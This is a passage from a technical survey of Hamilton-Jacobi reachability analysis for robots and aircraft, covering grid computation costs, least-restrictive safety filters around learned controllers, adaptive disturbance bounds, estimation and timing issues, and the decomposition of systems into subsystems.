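# Scaling reachability-based safety verification to high-dimensional systems: decomposition, warm-starting and adaptive grids

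## Reachable sets, value functions and the cost of a grid

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory for finding the situations from which a machine can still avoid an accident. An engineer supplies a mathematical model of how the machine moves, a description of what counts as failure, and limits on the controls and on outside influences such as wind. The computation classifies every possible situation as safe if some way of steering avoids failure under any outside influences within the limits, and as unsafe otherwise. Applications include automatic aircraft landing, aerial refuelling and quadcopter flight.

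The mathematics comes from differential games, in which two players steer the same moving system toward opposite ends. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, proved that the dangerous states are exactly those where the solution of a certain partial differential equation is zero or negative, and current practice rests on this result. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a tutorial by Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), distinguishes the method from other ways of verifying a controller because it works for general nonlinear motion, treats disturbances formally, and can represent sets of any shape. The drawback is that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

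### States, inputs and failure

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, and the length n of the list is the state dimension. A car driving straight at a wall needs two numbers: its distance p from the wall and its velocity v, which is negative when the car moves toward the wall. A standard quadcopter model needs ten (three positions, three velocities, pitch, roll, and the pitch and roll rates).

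The state changes according to

ẋ = f(x, u, d)

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, u is the control (braking, thrust, steering) and d is the disturbance, which covers wind, model error and anything else outside the controller's command. Both inputs stay within fixed bounds. The usual technical assumptions on f ensure that a starting state and a history of inputs determine one trajectory and no other.

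The failure set contains the states that count as a violation. For the car, it is every state with p ≤ 0. Bansal and colleagues give the example of two aircraft, where the failure set is every state in which the planes are closer than the five miles American regulators require, and the second pilot's inputs are the disturbance. Many papers call this the target set, a name that comes from problems where the aim is to reach the set. A failure function l(x) represents the failure set by being at most 0 on it and positive everywhere else. The usual choice is signed distance, so for the car l is p.

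The guarantee also assumes that the disturbance at each instant may depend on the control up to and including that instant, but not on later control. Game theorists call this a non-anticipative strategy, and it gives the disturbance a slight informational advantage. Bansal and colleagues explain that the guarantee must cover whichever wind within the bound happens to be worst for the pilot's chosen control, even though the wind does not react to the pilot. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, use the same convention in a more general theory that covers reaching a goal as well as avoiding a hazard.

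### Sets, tubes and the value function

The backward reachable set contains the states from which the system will be in the failure set at a given later time, even under the best control. The backward reachable tube contains the states from which it will enter the failure set at some point up to that time.

The car example shows why safety verification needs the tube. The car starts 1 m from the wall, moving toward it at 2 m/s, and can brake at 1 m/s² at most. Under full braking, it stops after 2 s, 1 m past the wall. The model doesn't include the collision, so if the same acceleration continues, the car moves back through the wall and is 1 m in front of it again after 4 s. The starting state is therefore outside the 4-second set but inside the 4-second tube.

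To compute the tube, one replaces the yes-or-no question with a number. Score a trajectory by the lowest value of l along it. The value function V is that score when the control raises it as far as possible and the disturbance lowers it as far as possible:

V(x, t) = inf over disturbance strategies, sup over controls, of the minimum of l along the trajectory from time t to time 0

Time counts up to zero, so t is negative and a longer horizon means a more negative t. If V is at most 0, the state is unsafe and belongs to the tube. If V is positive and l is a distance, V is the clearance that the best control can guarantee in the worst case. Letting the horizon grow without limit gives a function V*(x) of the state alone. The safe set contains the states where V* is positive and is the complement of the infinite-horizon tube. Within this set, a safety filter lets another controller act freely.

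Sign conventions vary between papers. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) measure cost where others measure clearance, so their safe states have V ≤ 0 and every maximum becomes a minimum and vice versa. The two conventions are equivalent.

### The variational inequality

Nobody can search through all possible histories of control and disturbance. Dynamic programming avoids the search by turning the definition of V into a condition that has to hold at each state separately. Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*, write it as

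min { ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V), l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, 0) = l(x)

H(x, ∇V) = max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d)

This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality. The gradient ∇V gives the slope of V along each state dimension, and f is the state's velocity. Their dot product is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. The Hamiltonian H is that rate under the best control against the worst disturbance.

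The term ∂V/∂t is the rate at which the value at a fixed state changes with the starting time. Where ∂V/∂t + H equals zero, V stays constant along a trajectory on which both inputs are optimal. This happens while the trajectory's worst moment is still ahead, because moving toward that moment does not change how bad it will be.

The term l − V keeps V from exceeding l, because the minimum over time includes the present moment. Where V equals l, the present is the worst moment, and the system can do at least as well from then on. Setting the outer minimum to zero requires both expressions to be non-negative everywhere and at least one of them to be zero at each state. Without l − V, the equation becomes the one for the backward reachable set, which allows the car to reverse through walls.

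Mathematicians call a limit such as l an obstacle. Pure avoidance needs only one obstacle, but Fisac, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints*, derived a version with two for problems where a system must reach a moving target without violating moving constraints. They showed that the movement adds no computation.

The gradient of V can be undefined at some states. For example, if a vehicle heading for a pillar can pass it equally well on the left or the right, V has a crease along the line where the two options tie. Mitchell (2005), in slides for a software toolbox that many later papers use, explains that a solution in the ordinary sense usually does not exist. The appropriate function is the viscosity solution, which is continuous but not differentiable everywhere, and the 2005 theorem of Mitchell and colleagues is about that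 solution. A numerical method must therefore handle creases and still converge to the viscosity solution.

### One backward step on a grid

The standard method stores V at the points of a regular grid over the state space. It initially sets V equal to l at every grid point, then works backward in time. One step of length Δt goes as follows.

1. At every grid point, estimate the slope of V in each dimension from the values at neighbouring points. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, use a fifth-order formula that reads six cells per dimension.
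2. Choose the control that makes ∇V · f largest and the disturbance that makes it smallest. When an input simply adds to the motion, only the sign of a slope matters, and the answer is full effort one way or the other. In the tutorial's example of a car at constant speed, the optimal steering is hard left or hard right according to the sign of the slope of V in the heading angle.
3. Set V_new = V_old + Δt · H.
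4. Wherever V_new exceeds l, put l in its place. Weekly and Bayen take the minimum with V_old instead, which leads to the same tube when the iteration starts from l.
5. Repeat until nothing changes by more than a small tolerance. In their double-integrator examples (position and speed only), Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues used steps of 0.01 and stopped when no value moved by more than 0.001.

The computation becomes unstable if information crosses more than about one cell per step, so Weekly and Bayen keep the time step Δt times the fastest speed on the grid below 0.75 of the grid spacing. A finer grid therefore needs more steps as well as more points. Their scheme also adds a little artificial smoothing, known as Lax-Friedrichs dissipation, to keep the solution stable at the creases.

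The result is an approximation. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026), which extends the method to systems that switch between modes, notes that an exact answer would need infinitely fine spacing in both space and time. Weekly and Bayen give a hint of how much error remains at practical resolutions. They ran their solver and an established library from Stanford on the same four-dimensional pursuit problem, with grids of 31 to 51 points per dimension. At default settings, their tube was 7.1 to 7.5 per cent smaller than the library's. The difference came from two seemingly minor choices, how each program extends V past the edge of the grid and how much smoothing it adds. When both choices were aligned, the tubes agreed to within 0.6 per cent. Agreement between programs does not guarantee that either is accurate, and a tube that is too small can mark unsafe states as safe.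 When papers in this field call a shortcut "exact", they mean that it adds no error beyond what the grid already has.

### Braking before a wall

The car is a double integrator, which is simple enough to solve by hand. Its equations are ṗ = v and v̇ = u, with u between −a and a, and for now there is no disturbance.

If the car is moving away from the wall or standing still, its closest approach is where it is now, and V* = p. If it is moving toward the wall, the best control is full braking. The car then stops after |v|/a seconds and covers v²/2a on the way, so

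V* = p − v²/2a for v < 0

A state moving toward the wall is unsafe when p is at most v²/2a. For a = 1 m/s², the margin is 2 m at a speed of 2 m/s and 8 m at 4 m/s. The boundary of the safe set is a parabola in the plane of position and speed. It depends on a, so a car whose brakes weaken needs a new boundary.

The formula satisfies the variational inequality. For example, when p = 3, v = −2 and a = 1, V* = 1. The slope of V* is 1 in position and −v/a = 2 in velocity. Since the slope in velocity is positive, the best control is u = +1, and the Hamiltonian is H = 1 · (−2) + 2 · 1 = 0. The obstacle term l − V* is 2, so the smaller of the two is 0, as required. When v = +2 instead, the slopes are 1 and 0, H is 2, and l − V* is 0, so the minimum is again 0. In general, the term that equals zero is H when v is negative and l − V* when v is positive.

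The grid method reaches the same answer in small time steps. Suppose it starts with V = p and uses Δt = 0.1 s. The slope of V with respect to speed is initially zero, so H equals v. At v = −2, the first step lowers V to p − 0.2. At v = +2, it would raise V to p + 0.2, but taking the minimum with l returns it to p. By the second step, V has a slope of 0.1 with respect to speed for states moving toward the wall, so braking adds 0.1 to H, and V at v = −2 drops by 0.19 to p − 0.39. Each further drop is 0.01 smaller than the one before. The drops reach zero after twenty steps, or 2 s of backward time, which is how long the car takes to stop. Taking the minimum with the previous value then prevents V from rising again. The drops total 2.1 m, compared with 2 m from the formula. The extra 0.1 m comes from the coarse time step and shrinks as the step gets smaller.

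Now suppose gusts act as a disturbance, accelerating the car by up to 0.5 m/s² in either direction. In the worst case they always push toward the wall, leaving 0.5 m/s² of net braking, and the margin at 2 m/s doubles to 4 m. If the gusts were stronger than the brakes, they could eventually push the car into the wall from any distance, so the safe set would be empty.

### Counting the points

Few systems have a formula like the car's, and the rest need a grid that covers every combination of the state variables. With 50 points per dimension, a grid in n dimensions has 50ⁿ points. The memory column below assumes 4 bytes per point, the size of a single-precision number. The time column uses a 2021 estimate by Herbert and colleagues of 0.001 s for each point to converge.

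| State dimension | Grid points | Memory for one copy of V | Time at 0.001 s per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 10 kB | 2.5 seconds |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 25 MB | 1.7 hours |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 62.5 GB | 6 months |
| 10 | 9.8 × 10¹⁶ | about 390 petabytes | 3 million years |

A four-dimensional grid fits on a laptop, a six-dimensional grid needs a large server and a long computation, and a ten-dimensional grid is infeasible. In *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) calculates that a grid with 101 points per dimension has over 10⁸ points in four dimensions and over 10¹² in six. Storing a single function on the six-dimensional grid takes several terabytes.

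The memory figures are minimums. A finite-horizon controller may need V at every time step, so *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (2015) multiplies the storage by the number of steps kept. A hundred steps in six dimensions would take 6.25 TB. The infinite-horizon safe set needs only the final V*, plus working copies during the computation.

Faster hardware shortens the time per point but does not change the exponent. Weekly and Bayen, whose solver runs on graphics processors, acknowledge that "we only move the constants", and they still regard four dimensions as the limit for a full grid.

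Using ten points per dimension would shrink the ten-dimensional grid to 10¹⁰ points and 40 GB, which a server can hold, but the grid would be very coarse. In the quadcopter experiments of Herbert, Choi and colleagues, horizontal speed ranges from −3.5 to 3.5 m/s, so ten points are 0.78 m/s apart. For the braking car with a = 1, going from 2 m/s to the next grid speed of 2.78 m/s moves the edge of the safe set from 2 m to 3.9 m, a large shift compared with the quadcopter's flight space, which is 5 m across. A formula that uses six cells per dimension would also span more than half of the grid. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by 2ⁿ and doubles the number of time steps, so the work increases 32-fold in four dimensions and 2,048-fold in ten.

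### Why a smooth answer does not remove the cost

These counts may overstate how much storage is needed. The car's value function is a straight line on one side and a parabola on the other, so a handful of numbers describes it completely, yet the grid stores 2,500. If V in ten dimensions is similarly simple, 10¹⁶ numbers seem far more than necessary.

The objection is right for some problems, such as the linear-quadratic regulator, a classic control problem with linear motion, a quadratic cost and no limits on the inputs. Its value function is known in advance to be quadratic, so, as Lee points out, a small matrix can replace the grid. In ten dimensions the matrix has 55 independent entries. Reachability loses this structure because bounded controls, failure sets of arbitrary shape and a minimum over time produce creases and switches whose locations aren't known in advance. The car's parabola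 can be written as a short formula, but that formula had to be derived first.

Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, survey results on how many samples are needed to approximate an unknown function of d variables. They begin with functions whose slope is bounded. This is a natural class to compare with V, because a finite-horizon value function has bounded slopes under the usual assumptions but may have creases. On a unit cube with slopes of at most 1, any deterministic method that guarantees an error of at most ε needs at least (1/(8ε))ᵈ samples, which is 10¹⁰ for an error of 1/80 in ten dimensions.

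For any set of sample points, the proof uses the function equal to the distance to the nearest one. This function is zero at every sample and positive elsewhere. Its negative has the same values at the samples, so no method can tell the two apart from the data. If both are treated as value functions, the gaps between the samples are safe under one and unsafe under the other.

Even for infinitely smooth functions, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the dimension d. Krieg and Ullrich present a theorem of Novak and Woźniakowski showing that, when all derivatives are bounded by 1, guaranteeing an error below 1 at every point takes at least 2^⌊d/2⌋ samples. The proof uses sums of products of terms such as (x₁ + x₂) and (x₃ + x₄), which are linear in each variable separately. These functions require so many samples because the number of possible products doubles with every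 extra pair of variables, and each product has its own unknown coefficient.

In ten dimensions this bound is only 32 samples, so it is no evidence that a smooth ten-dimensional value function needs anything like 10¹⁶. It does rule out a general guarantee that smoothness keeps the number of samples manageable as the dimension grows. Krieg and Ullrich warn against the slogan "smoothness does not help", since other ways of measuring smoothness give milder growth. The theorems also concern functions known only through samples, but a value function satisfies a known equation, and a method that exploits it might do better than the bounds suggest.

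Random sampling does not avoid the difficulty either, at least for guarantees. It estimates the average of a function over the whole space with an error that falls as one over the square root of the number of samples, in any number of dimensions. But safety needs a bound on the error at every state, because a worst-case disturbance can push the system into whatever small region the estimate got wrong. For that kind of error, the exponential growth persists even for randomized algorithms and infinitely smooth functions.

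Krieg and Ullrich find structure more promising than smoothness. One of their examples is the partially separable function, a sum of pieces that each depend on only a few of the variables. For suitable classes of such functions, the number of samples needed for a given root-mean-square error grows only polynomially with d if the number of variables per piece grows no faster than the logarithm of d. However, the user has to know that the structure exists, and for a value function that knowledge has to come from the equations of motion.

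## What a safe set guarantees about a learned controller

"Verifying a learned controller" can mean either closed-loop verification or safety filtering. In closed-loop verification, an engineer proves that a machine steered by one particular trained network will stay out of the failure set. In safety filtering, the engineer leaves the network unexamined and adds a rule that overrides it before the machine leaves the safe set, so the guarantee covers any controller. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is mainly used for safety filtering. Closed-loop verifiers now handle far more state variables than grid-based reachability can, but each proof covers only one network.

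### Proving that one network is safe

Closed-loop verification works forward in time from a limited set of starting states. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) certifies a controller this way. At each step, the verifier computes which commands the network can issue from the current set of states, then a set containing every state the machine could reach before the next command. If none of these sets touches the failure set up to some horizon, the controller is safe until then. If a new set also fits entirely inside the previous one, the controller is safe for all time. Each set may include states the machine cannot reach, so a failed proof does not show that the controller is unsafe.

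Whether a proof succeeds depends on more than the number of states. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares verification tools on shared problems, including a quadcopter with 12 states. The quadcopter's network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and issues a command every 0.1 s. The drone can start anywhere within 0.4 m of the origin along each axis, moving at up to 0.4 m/s along each. The tool CORA proved in 33.4 s that, from every such start, the network brings the drone to the required altitude, between 0.94 and 1.06 m, over a horizon of 5 s. Yet CORA reached no verdict on a spacecraft docking problem with only four states. Simulated flights looked stable, but the computed set grew uncontrollably. Training also affects how long a proof takes. For a four-state robot steering around an obstacle, the proof took 412 s with an ordinary network and 2.3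 s with one trained to tolerate uncertainty about the robot's state.

Forward methods cope with many dimensions because they store a description of one moving set rather than a value for every combination of states. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) uses a description whose size is proportional to the square of the state dimension. The method bounded two seconds of motion for six coupled quadcopters, with a total of 72 states, in about 0.2 s of computing. Along the position axes, the computed set was on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 sampled trajectories.

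The result is narrower because the proof covers only one controller and one set of starting states. It doesn't show what a better controller could have done from other states. Long horizons are also difficult. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, states that such verifiers cannot handle unbounded horizons because approximation errors compound from step to step. The all-time certificate of Kresse and colleagues avoids this problem only if the sets stop growing. Large networks are difficult too. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit at hundreds of neurons, while the planners it considers have millions. A certificate also stops applying as soon as further training changes the network's weights, so it is poorly suited to a controller that is still learning.

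### Overriding any controller at the boundary

A safety filter needs only the converged value function V* and the current state. Let u_L be the command from the learned controller. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, gives the standard rule:

u = u_L(x) if V*(x) > 0

u = u*(x) if V*(x) = 0

The overriding control is the one that raises V* fastest, or lowers it least, against the worst disturbance:

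u*(x) = arg max over u, min over d, of ∇V*(x) · f(x, u, d)

Engineers call this a least-restrictive filter because it leaves the learned controller alone everywhere except at the boundary.

The variational inequality explains why the override works. Once V has converged, it no longer changes with time, so the inequality reduces to the requirement that the Hamiltonian H, the worst-case rate of change of V* under u*, is at least zero at every state. No disturbance within the bound can therefore make V* fall while u* is in force. (At creases, where V* has no gradient, the argument needs more care.)

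Suppose the car, which can brake at up to 1 m/s², approaches a wall at 2 m/s. At 2.5 m from the wall, V* = 0.5, and the learned controller may apply any input, including acceleration. At 2 m, V* = 0, and the filter switches to u*. Here u* is full braking, because V* at any given distance is higher for a slower approach, and the car stops just as it touches the wall. A practical filter switches slightly earlier, at V* = ε for some small positive ε, to leave room for numerical error.

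The filter must do more than block commands that lead directly into the failure set. Kresse and colleagues point out that a car may already be going too fast to stop when a collision is still several steps away. By the time a one-step check detects the collision, every available command leads to a crash. V* accounts for the whole future, so the filter intervenes while a safe command still exists.

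The argument does not depend on how u_L is produced. u_L can come from a neural network of any size, and the network can change at every training step. The computation needed for V* depends on the machine's state dimension, not on the size of the network. The filter guarantees only that the system avoids the failure set, so a poor controller will stay safe but may never finish its task.

The filter affects learning. In reinforcement learning, a controller improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. On-policy methods assume that the current controller chose every action in the training data, but the filter chooses some of them near the boundary of the safe set. Off-policy methods can learn from actions regardless of what chose them, so Herbert and colleagues consider them the better match for the filter.

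### Learning the disturbance bound during operation

The filter's guarantee holds only while the real disturbance stays within the bound used to compute V*. A generous bound shrinks the safe set and so restricts the system's movement, but the real disturbance may exceed a tight one. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* proposes refining the safety analysis from data as the system operates, alongside an arbitrary learning algorithm. The safe set can then grow when measured disturbances are small and shrink when they are large.

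Herbert and colleagues build on that framework. As the drone flies, it records the disturbance d at each state it visits, which is the part of its acceleration that the model leaves unexplained. Gaussian-process regression then turns these scattered, noisy measurements into an estimate for every state. The method returns a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The standard deviation is large where the drone has little data or where the wind itself is erratic. The new disturbance bound is

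D(x) = [μ(x) − 3σ(x), μ(x) + 3σ(x)]

which contains 99.7 per cent of a normal distribution. The drone then solves the variational inequality again with this D(x) and obtains a new V* and a new safe set.

Until that computation finishes, the drone has only the old V*, so it restricts itself to a smaller set where V* is at least c, a positive level chosen so that the old disturbance bound still holds there. Because u* can stop V* from falling at any state, it can keep V* at or above c just as it can keep it at or above zero. For the braking car, c = 1 means stopping a metre short of the wall.

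This retreat works best against a local disturbance, such as a fan near the floor that the drone can avoid by flying higher. It helps less against a change that affects every state. Suppose an unexpected gust pushes the car toward the wall at 0.5 m/s² everywhere on the road. V* now falls even under full braking, by a total of 2 m as the car slows from 2 m/s to a stop. The car is no longer guaranteed to stay in any level set of the old function, although a large enough c would still prevent this crash.

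### A simulated drone in changing wind

Herbert and colleagues tested the scheme in a simulator for the Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadcopter. The model has two states, height and vertical speed. The drone had to stay between 0.35 and 2.8 m while following a target that moved up and down between 0.35 and 2.3 m, so the target touched the lower limit. The initial disturbance bound was ±0.3 m/s².

The controller learned by soft actor-critic, an off-policy method that trains one network to choose actions and another to predict the reward that follows from them. Each network had 32 units per hidden layer. Training took about 15 minutes, and the filter was active throughout. At first the controller tracked the target badly and the filter often had to take over, but the filter intervened less as tracking improved. The safe set sometimes shrank even in steady conditions, because noise in the disturbance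 measurements looked like a change in the wind.

The experimenters then switched on a simulated fan on the floor. Its upward push averaged 3.0 m/s² at the lowest permitted height, ten times the initial bound, and weakened with altitude. When the drone descended and met the wind, it retreated to a smaller set and waited. Recomputing the safe set from scratch took 2.43 s. The accelerated method, which starts from the previous solution and works on a coarse grid before a fine one, took 0.71 s. The new safe set let the drone fly low again because the wind was pushing it away from the floor.

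The speedup was larger when the wind did not change. Routine updates averaged 0.13 s, compared with 2.60 s from scratch, a speedup of 20 times. After the wind changed, the speedup was 3.4 times, probably because the old solution is a better starting point when little has changed.

Neither saving shortened the drone's wait for a new safe set by much, because in this two-dimensional problem most of the delay after the wind arrived went into collecting data and fitting the Gaussian process. The altitude plots for the two methods look nearly the same. The same techniques matter more in higher dimensions, where computing the safe set takes minutes or hours.

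### The form of the model

The guarantee assumes that the disturbance d covers any error in the equations of motion. Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, object that the Gaussian-process approach treats the disturbance as independent of the control input, which is often false for robot arms. An arm holding an unexpectedly heavy object accelerates less than the model predicts, and the error grows with the torque. The filter may make this problem worse because it tends to use full effort, while the measurements may come mostly from gentle movements, for which the error is small.

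Shih and colleagues instead treat quantities such as mass and inertia as unknown parameters, and train a safety controller in simulation across many parameter values. During operation, they simulate that controller forward from the current state using the current parameter estimates. If the simulated motion stays far enough from the failure set, the robot may take any action. Otherwise, the safety controller takes over. This method scales to a six-state arm and an eight-state quadcopter without a grid, but it does not prove safety in the worst case, because the check depends on a learned controller and an estimated model.

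Choi, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data*, keep a proof and drop the equations. They assume only a limit L on how quickly the machine's velocity through the state space can change from one state to a nearby one under the same control. Suppose the machine once moved with velocity vᵢ at state xᵢ. At another state x, the same control must produce a velocity within L‖x − xᵢ‖ of vᵢ. Taking the worst velocity in that range for each recorded point, and then the best recorded point, gives

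Ĥ(x, ∇V) = max over i of [ ∇V · vᵢ − L‖x − xᵢ‖ ‖∇V‖ ]

This never exceeds the true Hamiltonian, so the resulting value function never exceeds the true one and the computed safe set lies inside the true safe set. Choi and colleagues used the method to expand the safe flight conditions of a simulated tiltrotor aircraft step by step, from near-hover to forward flight, keeping each experiment inside the safe set computed from earlier data. The proof requires a valid L and exact velocity measurements. Where data are sparse, the penalty term dominates and the safe set becomes small. The method still computes V on a grid, so it does not make high-dimensional systems easier to verify.

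*Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Lu, Gosain and colleagues, 2025) tests an adaptive safety filter on a Turtlebot 2, a small wheeled robot. The filter starts from an approximate model of the robot and becomes more conservative where the mismatch between model and robot threatens safety. It works with any off-policy learning method. They report safe learning on the real robot with minimal human intervention. This suggests that a filter can adapt to real modelling errors, though a demonstration on one slow ground robot is weak evidence about aircraft.

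### The disturbance bound

A three-sigma bound makes the guarantee probabilistic. The wind in the drone simulation follows a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, so roughly three draws in a thousand fall outside the bound even when the Gaussian process is exactly right. Briefly exceeding the bound does little harm unless it happens when the drone is at the edge of the safe set.

A more serious problem is that the 99.7 per cent applies to each state separately, while a safety guarantee needs the bound to hold at every state along the flight. If the errors at 1,000 states were independent, the chance that all of them lay within their bounds would be about 5 per cent. Errors at neighbouring states are strongly correlated, so the real figure is higher, but it cannot be calculated from the three-sigma rule alone. Herbert and colleagues describe the result as a high-probability guarantee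 but do not give a probability for a whole flight.

Learning from data also takes time. After the first unexpected gust, the filter keeps using the old bound until the measurements contradict the model, and only then retreats to a smaller set. If the drone is already close to the boundary by then, it may be too late.

### The state estimate

The filter evaluates V* at the current state, which a real robot knows only through noisy sensors. The Crazyflie simulation avoided this problem by assuming accurate positions from a motion-capture system. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, show how much can depend on that assumption. They simulated a quadcopter moving in a vertical plane under the worst-case wind, with noisy position measurements and a controller that tried to fly straight through an obstacle. Without a filter, all 2,000 runs ended in a collision. With a standard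 filter acting on the estimated position, 70.8 per cent did. The filter often took over when the true state was already unsafe.

Their remedy adds the uncertainty of the estimate to the state, enlarges the obstacle by κ times the largest standard deviation of the position error, and treats each surprising measurement as the move of a bounded adversary. With κ = 3, none of the 2,000 runs collided; with κ = 2, 1.55 per cent did.

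A simpler fix, adding a constant margin to the ordinary filter, did almost as well in this test. The margin was based on the typical uncertainty and the same κ of 3, and it cut collisions to 0.2 per cent. It did worse in a pursuit problem with deliberately noisy sensors, where one aircraft had to escape another. Two versions of the constant margin allowed collisions in 4 to 11 per cent of runs, compared with 0.1 to 2.5 per cent for the full method. But the full method intervened in more than nine runs out of ten, which leaves the learned controller little freedom to act on its own.

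Paudel and Borquez prove that, with κ = 3 and normally distributed errors, the probability of being outside the obstacle is at least 98.9 per cent at each instant. This does not bound the probability of a collision during the flight. The extra variables raise the quadcopter problem from six dimensions to nine, which is far too many for a grid, so they approximate the value function with a neural network. The proof assumes that this approximation is correct.

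### The moment of intervention

The filter rule assumes the override can begin the instant V* reaches zero, but a digital controller checks the state only at intervals and holds its command constant in between. If the braking car is moving at 2 m/s and its learned controller accelerates toward the wall for 0.1 s, V* drops by 0.41 m. A car with a margin of 0.4 m at one check can therefore be unable to stop before the wall by the next. At 4 m/s the drop is 0.81 m, so a fixed margin that suits one speed won't suit the other.

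Borquez calculates the margin from the dynamics. The solver starts from V* and runs backward for one sampling interval, this time choosing both the control and the disturbance to lower the value. The result identifies the set of all states from which the machine could become unsafe before the next check, and the filter takes over at the boundary of that larger set.

The test simulated a car moving at 0.3 m/s among round obstacles, with a controller that ignored them. Borquez assumed perfect knowledge of the state and an exact model to isolate the effect of timing. Each entry for safe runs is out of 100.

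| Sampling interval | Distance travelled per interval | Safe runs, standard filter | Safe runs, expanded boundary | Median depth of collision, expanded boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 3 cm | 11 | 67 | 7.5 mm |
| 0.2 s | 6 cm | 5 | 82 | 5.7 mm |
| 0.3 s | 9 cm | 6 | 85 | 16.3 mm |
| 0.4 s | 12 cm | 6 | 86 | 12.1 mm |

The standard filter failed in about nine out of ten runs even at the shortest interval. The controller was an unusually hard test because it repeatedly drove at obstacles, but a network early in its training may behave similarly. Surprisingly, the expanded boundary did better with longer intervals. Borquez suggests this is because the margin grows with the interval and assumes a controller that always chooses the most dangerous action, while the tested controller simply did not take safety into account.

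Between 14% and 33% of runs still ended in a collision. The expanded boundary ensures that the override starts from a safe state, but V* is computed for an override that can then adjust its command continuously, which a digital controller cannot do. Grid error may also explain some of these collisions, because the median collision was shallower than the 2 cm grid spacing. Removing the timing gap would require computing the safe set for commands that stay fixed between checks. Closed-loop verifiers, such as the one by Kresse and colleagues, already include this restriction because they bound every state the machine can visit while each command is in force.

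## Splitting a system into self-contained subsystems

Every guarantee in the previous section requires V*, which can be computed on a full grid only up to about four dimensions. In many higher-dimensional systems, some states never influence others. A drone's drift to the east, for example, may have no effect on its climb. Decomposition uses this independence to replace one large reachability problem with several small ones, each on its own grid. Chen, Herbert and Tomlin (2016), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition*, proved that the combined answer can be exact even when the small problems overlap. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, extended the result to tubes, disturbances and goal-reaching problems. The accuracy of the combined answer depends on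 what the subsystems share and on the shape of the failure set.

### Which states belong together

Write the full state as z and divide it into three groups, z₁, z₂ and z_c, where c stands for "common". The system has two self-contained subsystems if its equations of motion take the form

ż₁ = f₁(z₁, z_c, u)

ż₂ = f₂(z₂, z_c, u)

ż_c = f_c(z_c, u)

Subsystem 1 has the state x₁ = (z₁, z_c) and subsystem 2 has the state x₂ = (z₂, z_c). Since z₂ appears in neither f₁ nor f_c, the future of x₁ depends only on its current value and the control. The definition extends to any number of subsystems.

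To find the subsystems, start with one state, add every state that appears in its equation of motion, and repeat until nothing new turns up. The Dubins car is a standard model of a vehicle that moves at constant speed v and can only steer:

ṗ_x = v cos θ, ṗ_y = v sin θ, θ̇ = ω

The equation for the position p_x contains the heading θ, and the equation for θ contains only the control ω, so the search stops at (p_x, θ). Starting from p_y gives (p_y, θ). The three-dimensional car therefore splits into two two-dimensional subsystems that share θ. The braking car from the first section does not split, because its position depends on its velocity and those are its only two states.

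A small change to the model can prevent a system from splitting into self-contained subsystems. If air resistance along each axis is proportional to the velocity along that axis, a drone's horizontal and vertical motion can stay in separate subsystems. If the resistance grows with the square of the total speed, each velocity enters the other's equation and the subsystems merge. *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (2018) calls the requirement that subsystems be self-contained "a strong assumption". Chen and colleagues consider it commonly met, because a vehicle's position coordinates often interact only weakly, through a variable such as its heading. Both judgements are reasonable, since simple vehicle models often split, while models of robot arms usually do not because the joints push on one another.

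Subsystems can be linked to different degrees:

- Fully decoupled subsystems have no states, controls or disturbances in common.
- Subsystems with shared states overlap, as the two halves of the Dubins car do in θ.
- Subsystems with a shared control respond to the same input, such as the car's steering ω.
- Subsystems with a shared disturbance feel the same unknown influence, such as a gust that turns the car.

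Subsystems can share states without difficulty as long as they don't share an input. For example, the mass of a rocket that burns fuel at a fixed rate affects motion along every axis, but no input affects the mass. Its starting value therefore determines all its later values, and each subsystem can treat it as a known function of time.

Subsystems with separate controls also need separate limits on those controls. *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations* (He, Mariappan and colleagues, 2025) divides the control into u₁, u₂ and a shared part u_c, and places one bound on the size of the whole vector. If size is measured by Euclidean length, a larger u₁ leaves less room for u₂. Two motors that share a battery with limited power are linked in this way, even if neither motor's control appears in the other's equation.

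### Failure in both subsystems or in either

Two operations connect the full state space with the smaller ones. Projection drops the states that a subsystem lacks, so proj₁(z) = (z₁, z_c). Back-projection goes the other way, from a set S₁ of subsystem states to all the full states that project into it:

proj₁⁻¹(S₁) = { z : (z₁, z_c) is in S₁ }

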